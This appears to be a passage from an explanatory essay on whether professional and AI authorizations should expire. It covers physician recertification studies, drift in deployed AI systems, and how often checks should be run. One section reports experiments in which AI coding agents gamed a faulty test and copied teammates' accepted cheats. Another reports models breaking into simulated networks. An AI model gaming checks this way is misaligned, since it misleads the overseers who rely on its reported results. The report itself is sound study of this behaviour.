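The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exempted older certificates from expiry, which let researchers test whether expiry improves medical care. American doctors need a state licence to treat patients, but many hospitals also expect a specialist certificate, so a doctor who loses that certificate can lose work. Doctors renew their certificates through a programme called maintenance of certification, which took effect in 2000. Those with lifelong certificates did not have to take part.

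*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to meet the requirement in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The groups had certified only two years apart, so they should have been similar apart from the requirement. The researchers followed more than 150,000 patients whom these doctors had treated in 2001, all in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They measured the patients' health care costs and the number of hospital admissions that better care outside hospital might have prevented.

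| Patients of | Admissions per 1,000, 1999–2000 | Admissions per 1,000, 2002–2005 | Yearly cost, 1999–2000 | Yearly cost, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who had to renew | 37.9 | 61.8 | $5,157 | $7,633 |
| Exempt doctors | 37.0 | 61.4 | $5,133 | $7,793 |

Admissions rose by more than 60 percent in both groups, probably in large part because the patients were getting older. After statistical adjustment, the increases differed by 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Even the most favourable end of that range is a reduction of less than 3 percent. Costs grew by $167 less per patient per year for patients whose doctors had to renew. That is about 2.5 percent of the average cost, and a larger difference than chance would easily explain.

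In the interview *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), the researchers said that their results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality. That is fair for quality in general, since hospital admissions depend on much besides the doctor, but it is too cautious about admissions, because the study makes a large benefit there unlikely. The researchers also noted that the programme had since become more continuous.

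The same issue of JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, included a second study, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues. It compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifelong ones at four hospitals for military veterans. Across 68,213 patients, the two groups of doctors did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of care, which included cancer screening, blood pressure control and the use of aspirin after a heart attack.

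With so few doctors, the study could have missed real differences. For aspirin after a heart attack, the odds ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.68. Age is also hard to separate from the type of certificate. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but almost everyone certified before 1990 had a lifelong certificate and almost everyone certified later had a limited one, so they had hardly any doctors with the same length of service but different certificates to compare. Gray largely avoids this problem by choosing neighbouring years, which makes that study the stronger of the two.

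Later studies have mostly compared doctors who renewed their certificates with doctors who let them lapse. In *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* (2018), Gray and colleagues looked at 1,260 internists 20 years after their first certification. Those who had kept their certification scored slightly higher on five measures of whether patients received recommended care, according to I.M. Matters' *ABIM study finds MOC status associated with higher HEDIS process measures* (2018). ABIM paid for the study. Doctors who choose to renew may be more conscientious and might have scored just as well without the requirement, so the comparison can't establish how a rule affects doctors who have no choice.

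Research on deaths has the same problem. Norcini, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between initial American Board of Internal Medicine certification*, studied Pennsylvania patients hospitalized with heart attacks or heart failure. Patients treated by a certified doctor died less often, but ABIM acknowledges in *Hospitalized heart attack and heart failure patients die less frequently* that the study cannot show that certification caused the difference.

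Studies of cardiologists who open blocked heart arteries with a thin tube suggest that practice may matter more than certification. The American College of Cardiology's *Are There Differences in PCI Outcomes Between Certified and Non-Certified Physicians?* (2015) describes a study of 510,708 patients and 5,175 doctors. Of the certified doctors, 78 percent had done at least 50 such procedures, compared with 56 percent of the others. When the study adjusted for experience and other differences, the certified doctors' patients were slightly less likely to die in hospital.

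NBPAS, a rival certifying body, adds in its commentary *Association of physician certification in interventional cardiology with in-hospital outcomes* that doctors who had let their certificates lapse did no worse, and concludes that the study supports initial certification but not renewal. NBPAS has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is a natural reading if the lapsed group was large enough to reveal a difference.

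*Association Between 30-Day Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention and Education and Certification* (Khatana, Fiorilli and colleagues, 2018) found that patients of certified cardiologists in New York State had modestly lower death rates, but not after adjustment for how many procedures each doctor did. Doing more procedures still predicted lower death rates. Practice may not fully explain this, because busy cardiologists may also work in better hospitals. Still, for a procedure of this kind, the result favours counting how many a doctor has done recently over relying on a ten-year certificate.

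The examination seems to measure something useful. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* describes a 2024 study of nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors and half a million hospital stays. Doctors who scored higher on their first examination had fewer patient deaths and readmissions. Because the study covered only new doctors, it does not show that retaking the examination makes experienced doctors safer.

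Peri and Eisenberg cite an analysis of 33 studies of maintenance of certification. Doctors who took part had better results in 16 studies and worse results in three, while the other 14 found no link between taking part and results. Most of the studies could not separate the effect of the programme from the kind of doctor who takes part, so the better results in those 16 should not all be credited to the programme.

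One clear effect of expiry is that many more people seek recertification. When recertification in internal medicine was voluntary, fewer than 10 percent of eligible doctors took it. Family doctors' certificates have always expired, and *Predictors of Attrition From Family Medicine Board Certification* (Liaw, Wingrove and colleagues, 2018) found that only 5.6 percent of those certified between 1980 and 2000 never tried to renew. The specialties differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

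It is much less certain that turning up for a periodic examination improves doctors' work. The doctors studied were mostly in continuous practice, so the studies test whether the examination keeps active professionals up to date, not whether a time limit protects patients from someone who has stopped practising.

### Objections to expiry

Cost is the most common complaint. According to Peri and Eisenberg, maintaining a certificate costs a specialist about $23,000 over ten years and a subspecialist about $40,000. Most of that is the value of the doctors' own time. In the formula, a higher cost is a reason to check less often, not to stop checking. If a check costs four times as much, the best interval between checks doubles.

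Renewal could also save more money than it costs. Gray's 2014 study included about 88 patients for each doctor who had to renew. If the requirement saved $167 per patient, it saved about $14,700 a year per doctor, far more than the $2,300 a year that renewal costs. The comparison is rough because the cost estimate comes from a later and more demanding version of the programme, and cheaper care is not necessarily better. Doctors pay for renewal while Medicare gets the saving, which explains why they complain even if the programme saves money overall.

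Expiry can exclude people who are able to do the work. Family doctors in Liaw and colleagues' study were more likely never to attempt renewal if they had trained abroad, were men, or were at least 30 when first certified. It is unclear from the study's abstract whether these doctors were less able, had retired, or had found the process too difficult. People who take a long break to raise children or recover from illness also face a deadline at a bad time.

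Extensions, affordable retraining and supervised work can reduce the exclusion, and the rule should include them from the start. Without expiry, a regulator must choose whom to investigate, and complaints or prejudice may fall more heavily on the same outsiders. A common expiry date treats everyone alike, though it doesn't make the burden equal.

Many doctors regard renewal as box-ticking. Under the usual system, an hour of education earns one credit, whether or not the doctor learns anything. Critics of the examination say that doctors cram for it and soon forget the material, and that they must take it without the reference works they would use with a patient. The 2013 opinion piece *Maintenance of Certification* argues that doctors should certify "once and for life" and then direct their own learning, because only they know what their patients need.

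The complaint about credits is largely justified, but it is about what the check contains. A test that finds few failures is expensive at any interval, and the solution is a better test, such as one that lets doctors look things up as they do at work. Leaving everything to the individual is harder to defend, given how poorly people judge their own weaknesses. Doctors with lifelong certificates could choose to renew them, but Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013) found in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* that few did. The others may have kept up in other ways, but an employer could not tell from the certificate.

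Expiry can also protect those who already hold power in a profession. A certifying body that sets the requirement, runs the test and collects the fee has a reason to ask for more than patients need. When ABIM expanded its programme in 2014 with an assessment every two years, internists were in "open revolt", according to *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017). Petitions among cardiologists gathered more than 22,000 signatures.

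Competition between certifying bodies would put downward pressure on fees. But doctors choose and pay the certifier, and patients can rarely judge the test, so certifiers might compete by making renewal easier. It would be safer for one public body to set the standard and let several organizations run the checks. The FAA, for example, requires American pilots to have a flight review but lets them choose the instructor.

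Established professionals can also protect themselves by exempting existing certificate holders from a new time limit. ABIM's exemption spared the doctors who had been tested longest ago, whose certificates were therefore the weakest evidence of their current ability. Fairness to people who were promised a lifelong certificate is a reason for a long transition, perhaps with free retraining, but a poor reason for never checking them again.

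## What changes around an AI model whose weights stay fixed

An AI model does not lose skill while it sits unused. If a hospital stops using a model for a year and then runs the same weights in exactly the same setting, including the instructions, software and hardware, the model will respond as it did before.

A model with fixed weights may still word its responses to the same prompt differently, because most language models choose partly at random among the likely next words, but the probability of each response stays the same. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, covers agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves using tools. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third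 and had mixed results on the rest. A tester using the same weights and set-up should find much the same pattern next year.

Apart from the model's weights, most things about a deployed system can change after it is tested. Drift is the general name for these changes, which can occur in the system's inputs, components, surroundings or attackers.

### Different inputs

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for a disease on scans. The software raises an alarm for 90 percent of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95 percent of those who don't (its specificity). The hospital tests it in a specialist clinic, where 10 percent of patients have the disease, and later uses it to screen the general public, of whom 1 percent have it. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients from each group.

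| | Clinic (10% have the disease) | Screening (1% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Patients classified correctly | 94.5% | 95.0% |

If p is the share of patients with the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is:

0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

The software works exactly as before. It raises about as many false alarms but far fewer correct ones, because far fewer of the patients are sick. Doctors learned in the clinic to expect two alarms in three to be correct, but in screening only about one in six is. A hospital that tracked only the share of patients classified correctly would miss the problem, because that figure rises slightly. To keep two alarms in three correct during screening, the software would need a specificity of 99.55 percent.

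In this example only the mix of patients changed. A new scanner, or patients with other illnesses, could change the sensitivity and specificity too.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for such effects in real data. They used four standard types of prediction model on each of 32 datasets, which covered weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it on a later date, and divided its error on that date by its error at the time of training. They repeated this thousands of times with random dates and gaps. The models got worse as they aged in 91 percent of the 128 pairings of dataset and model type.

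Some models declined gradually, while others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network predicted accurately for a year before its errors rose sharply, although a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error stayed fairly low while the worst errors grew, so an average would have hidden the decline.

A fixed model always gives the same prediction for the same input, so its average error can change only if the inputs or the outcomes that go with them change. Vela and colleagues, who chose datasets without abrupt changes, therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data. Their results do show that a change too small to notice on a chart can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. The models were small, and each had learned from a single year of one kind of record, so the 91 percent figure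 can't be applied to large language models, which learn from far more varied material.

The more recent paper *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained small language models on radiology reports from 2017 to identify neck fractures and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. The later reports differed measurably from those of 2017 in patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures, length and vocabulary. The researchers scored the models with F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's fracture findings that are correct with the share of fractures it finds.

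Across 90-day windows, the smallest model averaged 0.62 (standard deviation 0.10) and a larger one averaged 0.87 (standard deviation 0.06). A hospital that tested the smallest model in only one window could easily have measured 0.52 or 0.72. A different training method raised the averages to 0.75 and 0.89 and made the scores a little steadier.

These figures measure how much the scores changed, but they don't show whether the scores fell over time. Some of the change may come from shifts in how common fractures were, because F1 depends heavily on that. The scan-reading software in the table scores 0.77 in the clinic and 0.26 in screening, even though its capabilities are the same in both settings.

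### Different components

A test of an AI service covers the model's weights and everything between them and the user. In August and September 2025, three faults in that layer made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), this fault affected a small percentage of requests to one model from August 5 and more from August 29. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16 percent of that model's requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

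The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used one kind of chip, which caused errors as the models generated text. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that picks the most probable next words, so the user could receive the wrong word even when the model had calculated the right probabilities.

Anthropic had more trouble in the spring of 2026, this time with complaints about Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced them to three deliberate changes to the product, one of which contained a bug. The table lists the causes from both episodes.

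| What changed | Kind of component | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Serving software | August 5 to September 4, 2025 |
| Wrong setting on some servers | Serving software | August 25 to September 2, 2025 |
| Compiler bug | Serving software | Almost two weeks in 2025 |
| Models reasoned for less time by default | Settings | March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
| Software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Memory | March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
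| New instruction to write briefly | Instructions | April 16 to April 20, 2026 |

None of these changes touched the weights. The deleted reasoning came closest to human forgetting. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software then cleared it at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Fixing the software ended the problem without retraining.

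The instruction to write briefly limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop from the instruction to write briefly.

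Detecting such a drop takes a large test. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a change lowers this to 77 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of telling that difference from luck, a tester needs a separate set of about 2,900 questions for each version. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, but a test of a few hundred could still easily miss the change.

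In both episodes, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its 2025 evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from single mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong. InfoQ (2026) reports that in the 2026 episode, Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the software from its customers, and the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in that audit, but the symptoms match closely.

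The shorter reasoning time was different because Anthropic knew from its tests that the change slightly reduced quality, and accepted this in return for faster answers. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed it. A customer who had tested the product in February would have had no say in that decision.

Two episodes at one company do not show how common such faults are. Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts, and other providers may have had similar problems without describing them. The 16 percent figure comes from the worst hour for one model, so most users got normal answers most of the time. Still, Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chips that each need their own adjustments, and a test on one kind does not fully cover the others.

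The tools and data sources an AI system uses can change through no fault of its provider. Suppose a hospital's drug database switches from milligrams to micrograms. An AI system that still assumes milligrams will misread doses by a factor of a thousand, even though its weights, instructions and serving software haven't changed.

### When the weights do change

A provider sometimes replaces the model but keeps the product's name. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on the same day as the instruction to write briefly. Opus 4.7 wrote longer responses than Opus 4.6 and did better on hard problems. When Anthropic had both models review the code that contained the deletion bug, with enough surrounding code to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A new model may be better on average and still do worse at a particular customer's task, so the customer can't rely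 on the old model's test results.

Customers who use a model over the internet don't have the weight file, so they can't check it against a copy as the developer can. They have to rely on the provider's version name, which may stay the same when the provider changes the instructions or the servers.

Other systems keep learning from new data, which changes the weights and can overwrite older abilities. Even routine retraining can change how a model reaches its answers. When Vela and colleagues trained a model of hospital waiting times at different dates, a patient's age and gender raised the predicted wait in some versions, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. A hospital that had checked one version for unfair treatment of women would have to check the next one too.

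### Other agents in the surroundings

Companies increasingly have AI agents work in teams and build on each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects their behaviour, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was faulty and passed only code that gave a wrong answer. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

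Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

The teams' instructions also included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. This harmless-looking sentence made the same model cheat much more often, even without a bad example. Of the agents that worked alone and received the sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and did not receive it.

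A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so this result may not extend to other versions or tasks.

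Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or may simply learn from a teammate's code a method that passes when honest code can't. Both probably contribute, since agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones but still copied many that were rejected.

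To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a cheater in each. After three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem was 30 percent where the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because a problem that is easy to cheat on will produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. The experiments that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence.

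The effect persisted within a conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, which is not clearly higher than 32 percent. The influence seems to have come mainly from the text of the conversation, so it largely disappeared when that text was gone. A system that saves whole conversations as memory might keep the effect for longer.

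Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work. But they are evidence that testing an agent alone can lead to badly wrong predictions about how the same weights will behave in a team.

### Attackers who keep learning

A bank clerk who hears about a new fraud can watch for it the next day, but a model with fixed weights learns nothing from attacks unless someone changes its instructions, its safeguards or the model itself. Meanwhile, attackers can study their own failed attempts, and an attack that succeeds will probably work again on every copy of the system.

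A system's safety also depends on how many times it is attacked. Suppose each attack has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards. The probability that at least one succeeds is 10 percent after 100 attacks, 63 percent after 1,000 and almost 100 percent after 10,000. If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts for the same money, the system becomes less safe even though each attack is as likely to fail as before.

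Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing quickly. AISI tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

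The simulation had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until the following year. A network approved as secure in the spring of 2026 may have faced no AI attacker this capable when it was tested.

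The simulated network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. A criminal using the public versions would therefore find an attack harder. But safeguards on one company's models offer less protection once others can download a model of similar ability and run it themselves. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights were about as good at such tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risks for every organisation.

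These results concern break-ins to computer networks, so they are only indirect evidence of how long a model's own safeguards will hold against misuse. They apply more directly to the servers, tools and data sources that an AI system depends on. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, but this helps only if someone then fixes them.

AI has also been improving quickly at other technical work. METR tracks this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. At that pace, a system that passed a security test a year ago may now face attackers whose AI can handle technical tasks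 about eight times as long. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that this progress is getting harder to measure.

The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed the half-hour mark some time ago, and the measure works more as intended on longer tasks.

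Models have also improved less at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result. Breaking into a network is often such a task, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so defenders have little reason to feel reassured by slower progress in judgment.

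### Test results that lose their value

Sometimes neither the system nor the world has changed, but people discover that an old test measured less than they thought. A common reason is that the questions had leaked into the training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, and if the text includes a test and its answers, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems.

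Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80 percent. Researchers later find that 50 of the questions were in its training data, and that it had answered 48 of those correctly. It got 112 of the other 150 right, or about 75 percent. The better estimate of its accuracy on new questions is therefore 75 percent rather than 80, even though its weights have not changed.

Test questions that become public after a model is trained can't affect its fixed weights. They can still help a system that searches the web, and they may enter the next model's training data. If they do, comparing the two models on the same test would unfairly favour the new one.

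Testers also correct their own mistakes, which can change a model's measured performance even when the model stays the same. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The next month it corrected an error in its statistical method, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* now lists the figure as about 12 hours, a drop of 17 percent.

A test can also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less. In May, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. When a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score can't show whether it is slightly or far beyond the test's level. METR has since added longer tasks. It also has people review suspicious runs, because cheating can inflate a model's score.

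Other results turn out to be too low. Before a full test, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the software that gives it tools and manages its work. It also checks whether the model had enough room to reason before reaching a limit. A tester who later finds better instructions or tools may uncover abilities that the weights already contained.

AISI described its results for the two OpenAI models as "a floor, not a ceiling". The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, which show only what that model achieved with the tools, instructions and time it had. Someone with a better set-up might get further next year with the same weights.

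## Which reasons for a time limit hold for AI systems

A hospital tested an AI system for renewing prescriptions a year ago, and the developer has not changed its weights since. Of the seven reasons for letting a person's authority expire, skill loss from disuse is the only one that does not apply to this system at all. The other six still apply in some form, although most now depend on what has happened outside the model.

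| Reason | For a model with fixed weights | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost through disuse | Does not apply | Nothing |
| Loss the holder does not notice | Becomes a mismatch with new conditions | Monitoring and outside checks |
| Change in the holder, such as illness | Becomes a change or fault in another component | Event trigger, with monitoring for faults |
| Change in methods and tools | Applies, and the model can't catch up by itself | Event trigger |
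| Evidence of ability that grows old | Applies wherever conditions can change | Recent checked results, or a clock |
| Burden of proof on the holder | Applies, often more strongly | Clock |
| A regular chance to set new conditions | Applies where the terms are otherwise fixed | Clock |

### What remains of each reason

A model doesn't lose skill during a year in storage, so it would make no sense to suspend an AI system just because nobody had used it for 90 days. The hospital might still want to check the system before switching it back on, because the hospital's patients and drug list may have changed in the meantime. But they would have changed just as much if the system had been running every day.

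People often don't notice that they have lost a skill. A model doesn't lose skills, but it can become less suited to its work without its output showing this. In the previous section's example, most of the scan-reading software's alarms were false once the hospital began using it for screening. Each scan still looked ordinary, so software that flags unusual inputs might have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone had to compare the alarms with the patients' later diagnoses.

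In an AI system, the closest equivalent to illness is a fault in a component other than the model, such as the memory or the serving software. Deliberate changes to these components have known dates and can trigger a check, but bugs usually appear without warning.

New methods and tools are a stronger reason to check AI systems than to check people. A doctor who learns that a drug is no longer safe can stop prescribing it the same day, but a fixed model will keep renewing prescriptions for it until someone changes the model's instructions or data.

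Evidence about a model becomes outdated only if something relevant could have changed. If a chess program runs on the same disconnected computer for ten years, its first test is as informative at the end as at the beginning. Conditions in a hospital do change, but retesting a model there with last year's questions would mostly reproduce last year's score, so a renewal test needs recent cases.

The burden of proof should usually fall on the provider, which has the logs, knows which version ran on which day and can run thousands of test cases overnight. A regulator can do little of this from outside. Expiry is also less unfair to an AI system than to a person, since a model has no livelihood to lose and takes no parental leave, though its users can still suffer if it stops.

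As for new conditions, a legislature can change the law at any time, but a certificate or contract may guarantee the provider stable terms until it expires. Because AI changes so fast, there is good reason to keep that period short.

### Recent use as evidence

Making three landings gives a pilot practice and a logbook record. An AI system gains nothing from such practice, and a record of its work is useful only if someone checks the results.

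Utah has built this kind of checking into an experiment with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions first written by a doctor. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, says that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI may renew drugs in that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10 percent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agreement originally counted 250 renewals across all drugs. The new count is much better, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills show little about how the system handles asthma inhalers.

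If reviewers find no harmful error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent (roughly 3 ÷ 250, at 95 percent confidence). The later sampling adds evidence slowly. If the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is harmful, a 10 percent sample has only an 18 percent chance of including a harmful one in any given month, and a 91 percent chance over a year.

Reviewers also need to know what counts as an error. According to slides Utah prepared for its licensing board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible benchmark, but doctors can make the same mistake, such as renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped taking. Following up on patients would reveal some of these mistakes.

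One advantage of AI is that a thousand renewals by a thousand copies of a model are all evidence about the same weights, whereas a thousand landings by a thousand pilots are very little evidence about any one pilot. But the evidence applies only to that version of the model. If the company replaces it, the old record describes a system that nobody uses any more, even if the new one is better. A count of recent uses should therefore include only uses that have been checked, and it should start again after a major change.

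### One check for a thousand copies

Copying an AI system also changes how often it should be checked. The best interval between checks, in years, is √(2c/(rh)), where c is the cost of a check, r is the number of failures a year and h is the harm from a year of unnoticed failure. In the earlier example for people, c was $2,000, r was 0.05 and h was $80,000, so the best interval was one year.

Now let 1,000 copies of an AI system do the same job, each as harmful when unfit as one unfit person. They share all their components and fail together, so one check covers them all. The values of c and r stay the same, but h rises to $80 million:

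T = √(2 × 2,000 ÷ (0.05 × 80,000,000)) = √0.001 ≈ 0.032 years, or about 12 days

The harm is 1,000 times greater, and the interval between checks is about 32 times shorter because it shrinks with the square root of the harm. Keeping the yearly check would cost about $2 million a year, nearly all of it from unnoticed failures. Checking every 12 days would cut this to about $126,000. For a thousand people checked separately, the cost would be $4 million a year, so the copies are much cheaper to keep safe if someone checks them that often.

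The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Situation | Best interval |
|---|---|
| All copies fail together and one $2,000 check covers them | 12 days |
| The same, but the check costs $200,000 | 4 months |
| The same $2,000 check, but other safeguards catch nine in ten failures at once | 5 weeks |
| Copies fail separately and each needs its own $2,000 check | 1 year |

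Real systems probably fall between the extremes. A compiler bug can affect every copy, while a new scanner affects one hospital. Testing at the developer's office would not find faults local to a hospital, so each hospital needs its own check as well. If half of the failures in the example were shared and half local, the developer should run the shared check about every 16 days, and each hospital should run its own about every 17 months.

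The calculation also fails if users notice problems quickly. With checks every 12 days, a hidden fault lasts six days on average. If complaints always exposed it within two days, the scheduled checks would add almost nothing. But this depends on the kind of fault, because users are more likely to complain about garbled answers than about a slightly wrong dose.

A check that costs $2,000 may also be too weak to detect a small drop in accuracy, which can take thousands of questions. A smaller test every 12 days could miss the same drop repeatedly. At intervals this short, reviewing a steady sample of real work makes more sense than holding an examination.

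### A clock as a backstop

An event trigger works only if someone knows about the change, reports it and considers it important enough to require a review. Those conditions are hard to meet with software that changes every week. Many products would hardly ever have permission to run if every edit to their instructions required a full review, but providers who decide for themselves which changes are minor have a reason to classify significant changes that way.

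Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody reported, if the results arrive soon enough. A patient who gets too much of a blood thinner may bleed within days, but a cancer that the software misses may not be found for years. Someone also has to look at the figures and be able to stop the system.

A yearly check would have been of little use against Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026. The longest-lasting of the six was present for about five weeks, so it had only about a 10 percent chance of being there on the day of the check. Nobody had decided to introduce the 2025 faults, but the company's staff knew about the three product changes in 2026, so a rule that such changes trigger a check could have forced one. However, the tests before one of those changes had found no problem.

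A time limit is better justified by changes that last and build up slowly. If 20 updates each lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, each drop could be too small to set off an alarm, but together they would lower accuracy by ten points. A yearly check against the original standard, rather than against last month's version, would find the loss. The same applies to gradual changes in patients or in what attackers can do. A scheduled review can also reveal that the monitoring has stopped working, which is easy to miss because a working alarm is also silent when there is no problem.

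A time limit is therefore worth having as a backstop, but only if the review looks at more than the monitoring already covers. Rereading the same charts once a year adds paperwork without improving safety. The interval can also be much longer than the 12 days in the example, because the review only has to catch the lasting changes that triggers and monitoring miss.

### How existing rules end an AI system's authority

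Several legal and technical schemes already limit how long an AI system may operate or which changes it may undergo. The table includes one proposal, for certificates that set how independently an AI agent may act.

| Scheme | What ends authority | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act certificate | Expiry after at most four or five years, or withdrawal | Reassessment |
| US federal authorization to operate | End date, or an official's decision | New authorization |
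| US ongoing authorization | An official's decision after a scheduled or triggered review | New authorization |
| FDA clearance with a change plan | No end date, but significant changes outside the plan need approval | FDA review of the changed device |
| Utah agreement | Expiry after 12 months, or termination | Extension before expiry, at most twice |
| Autonomy certificate (proposal) | Change in the agent or its environment | Repeated certification |

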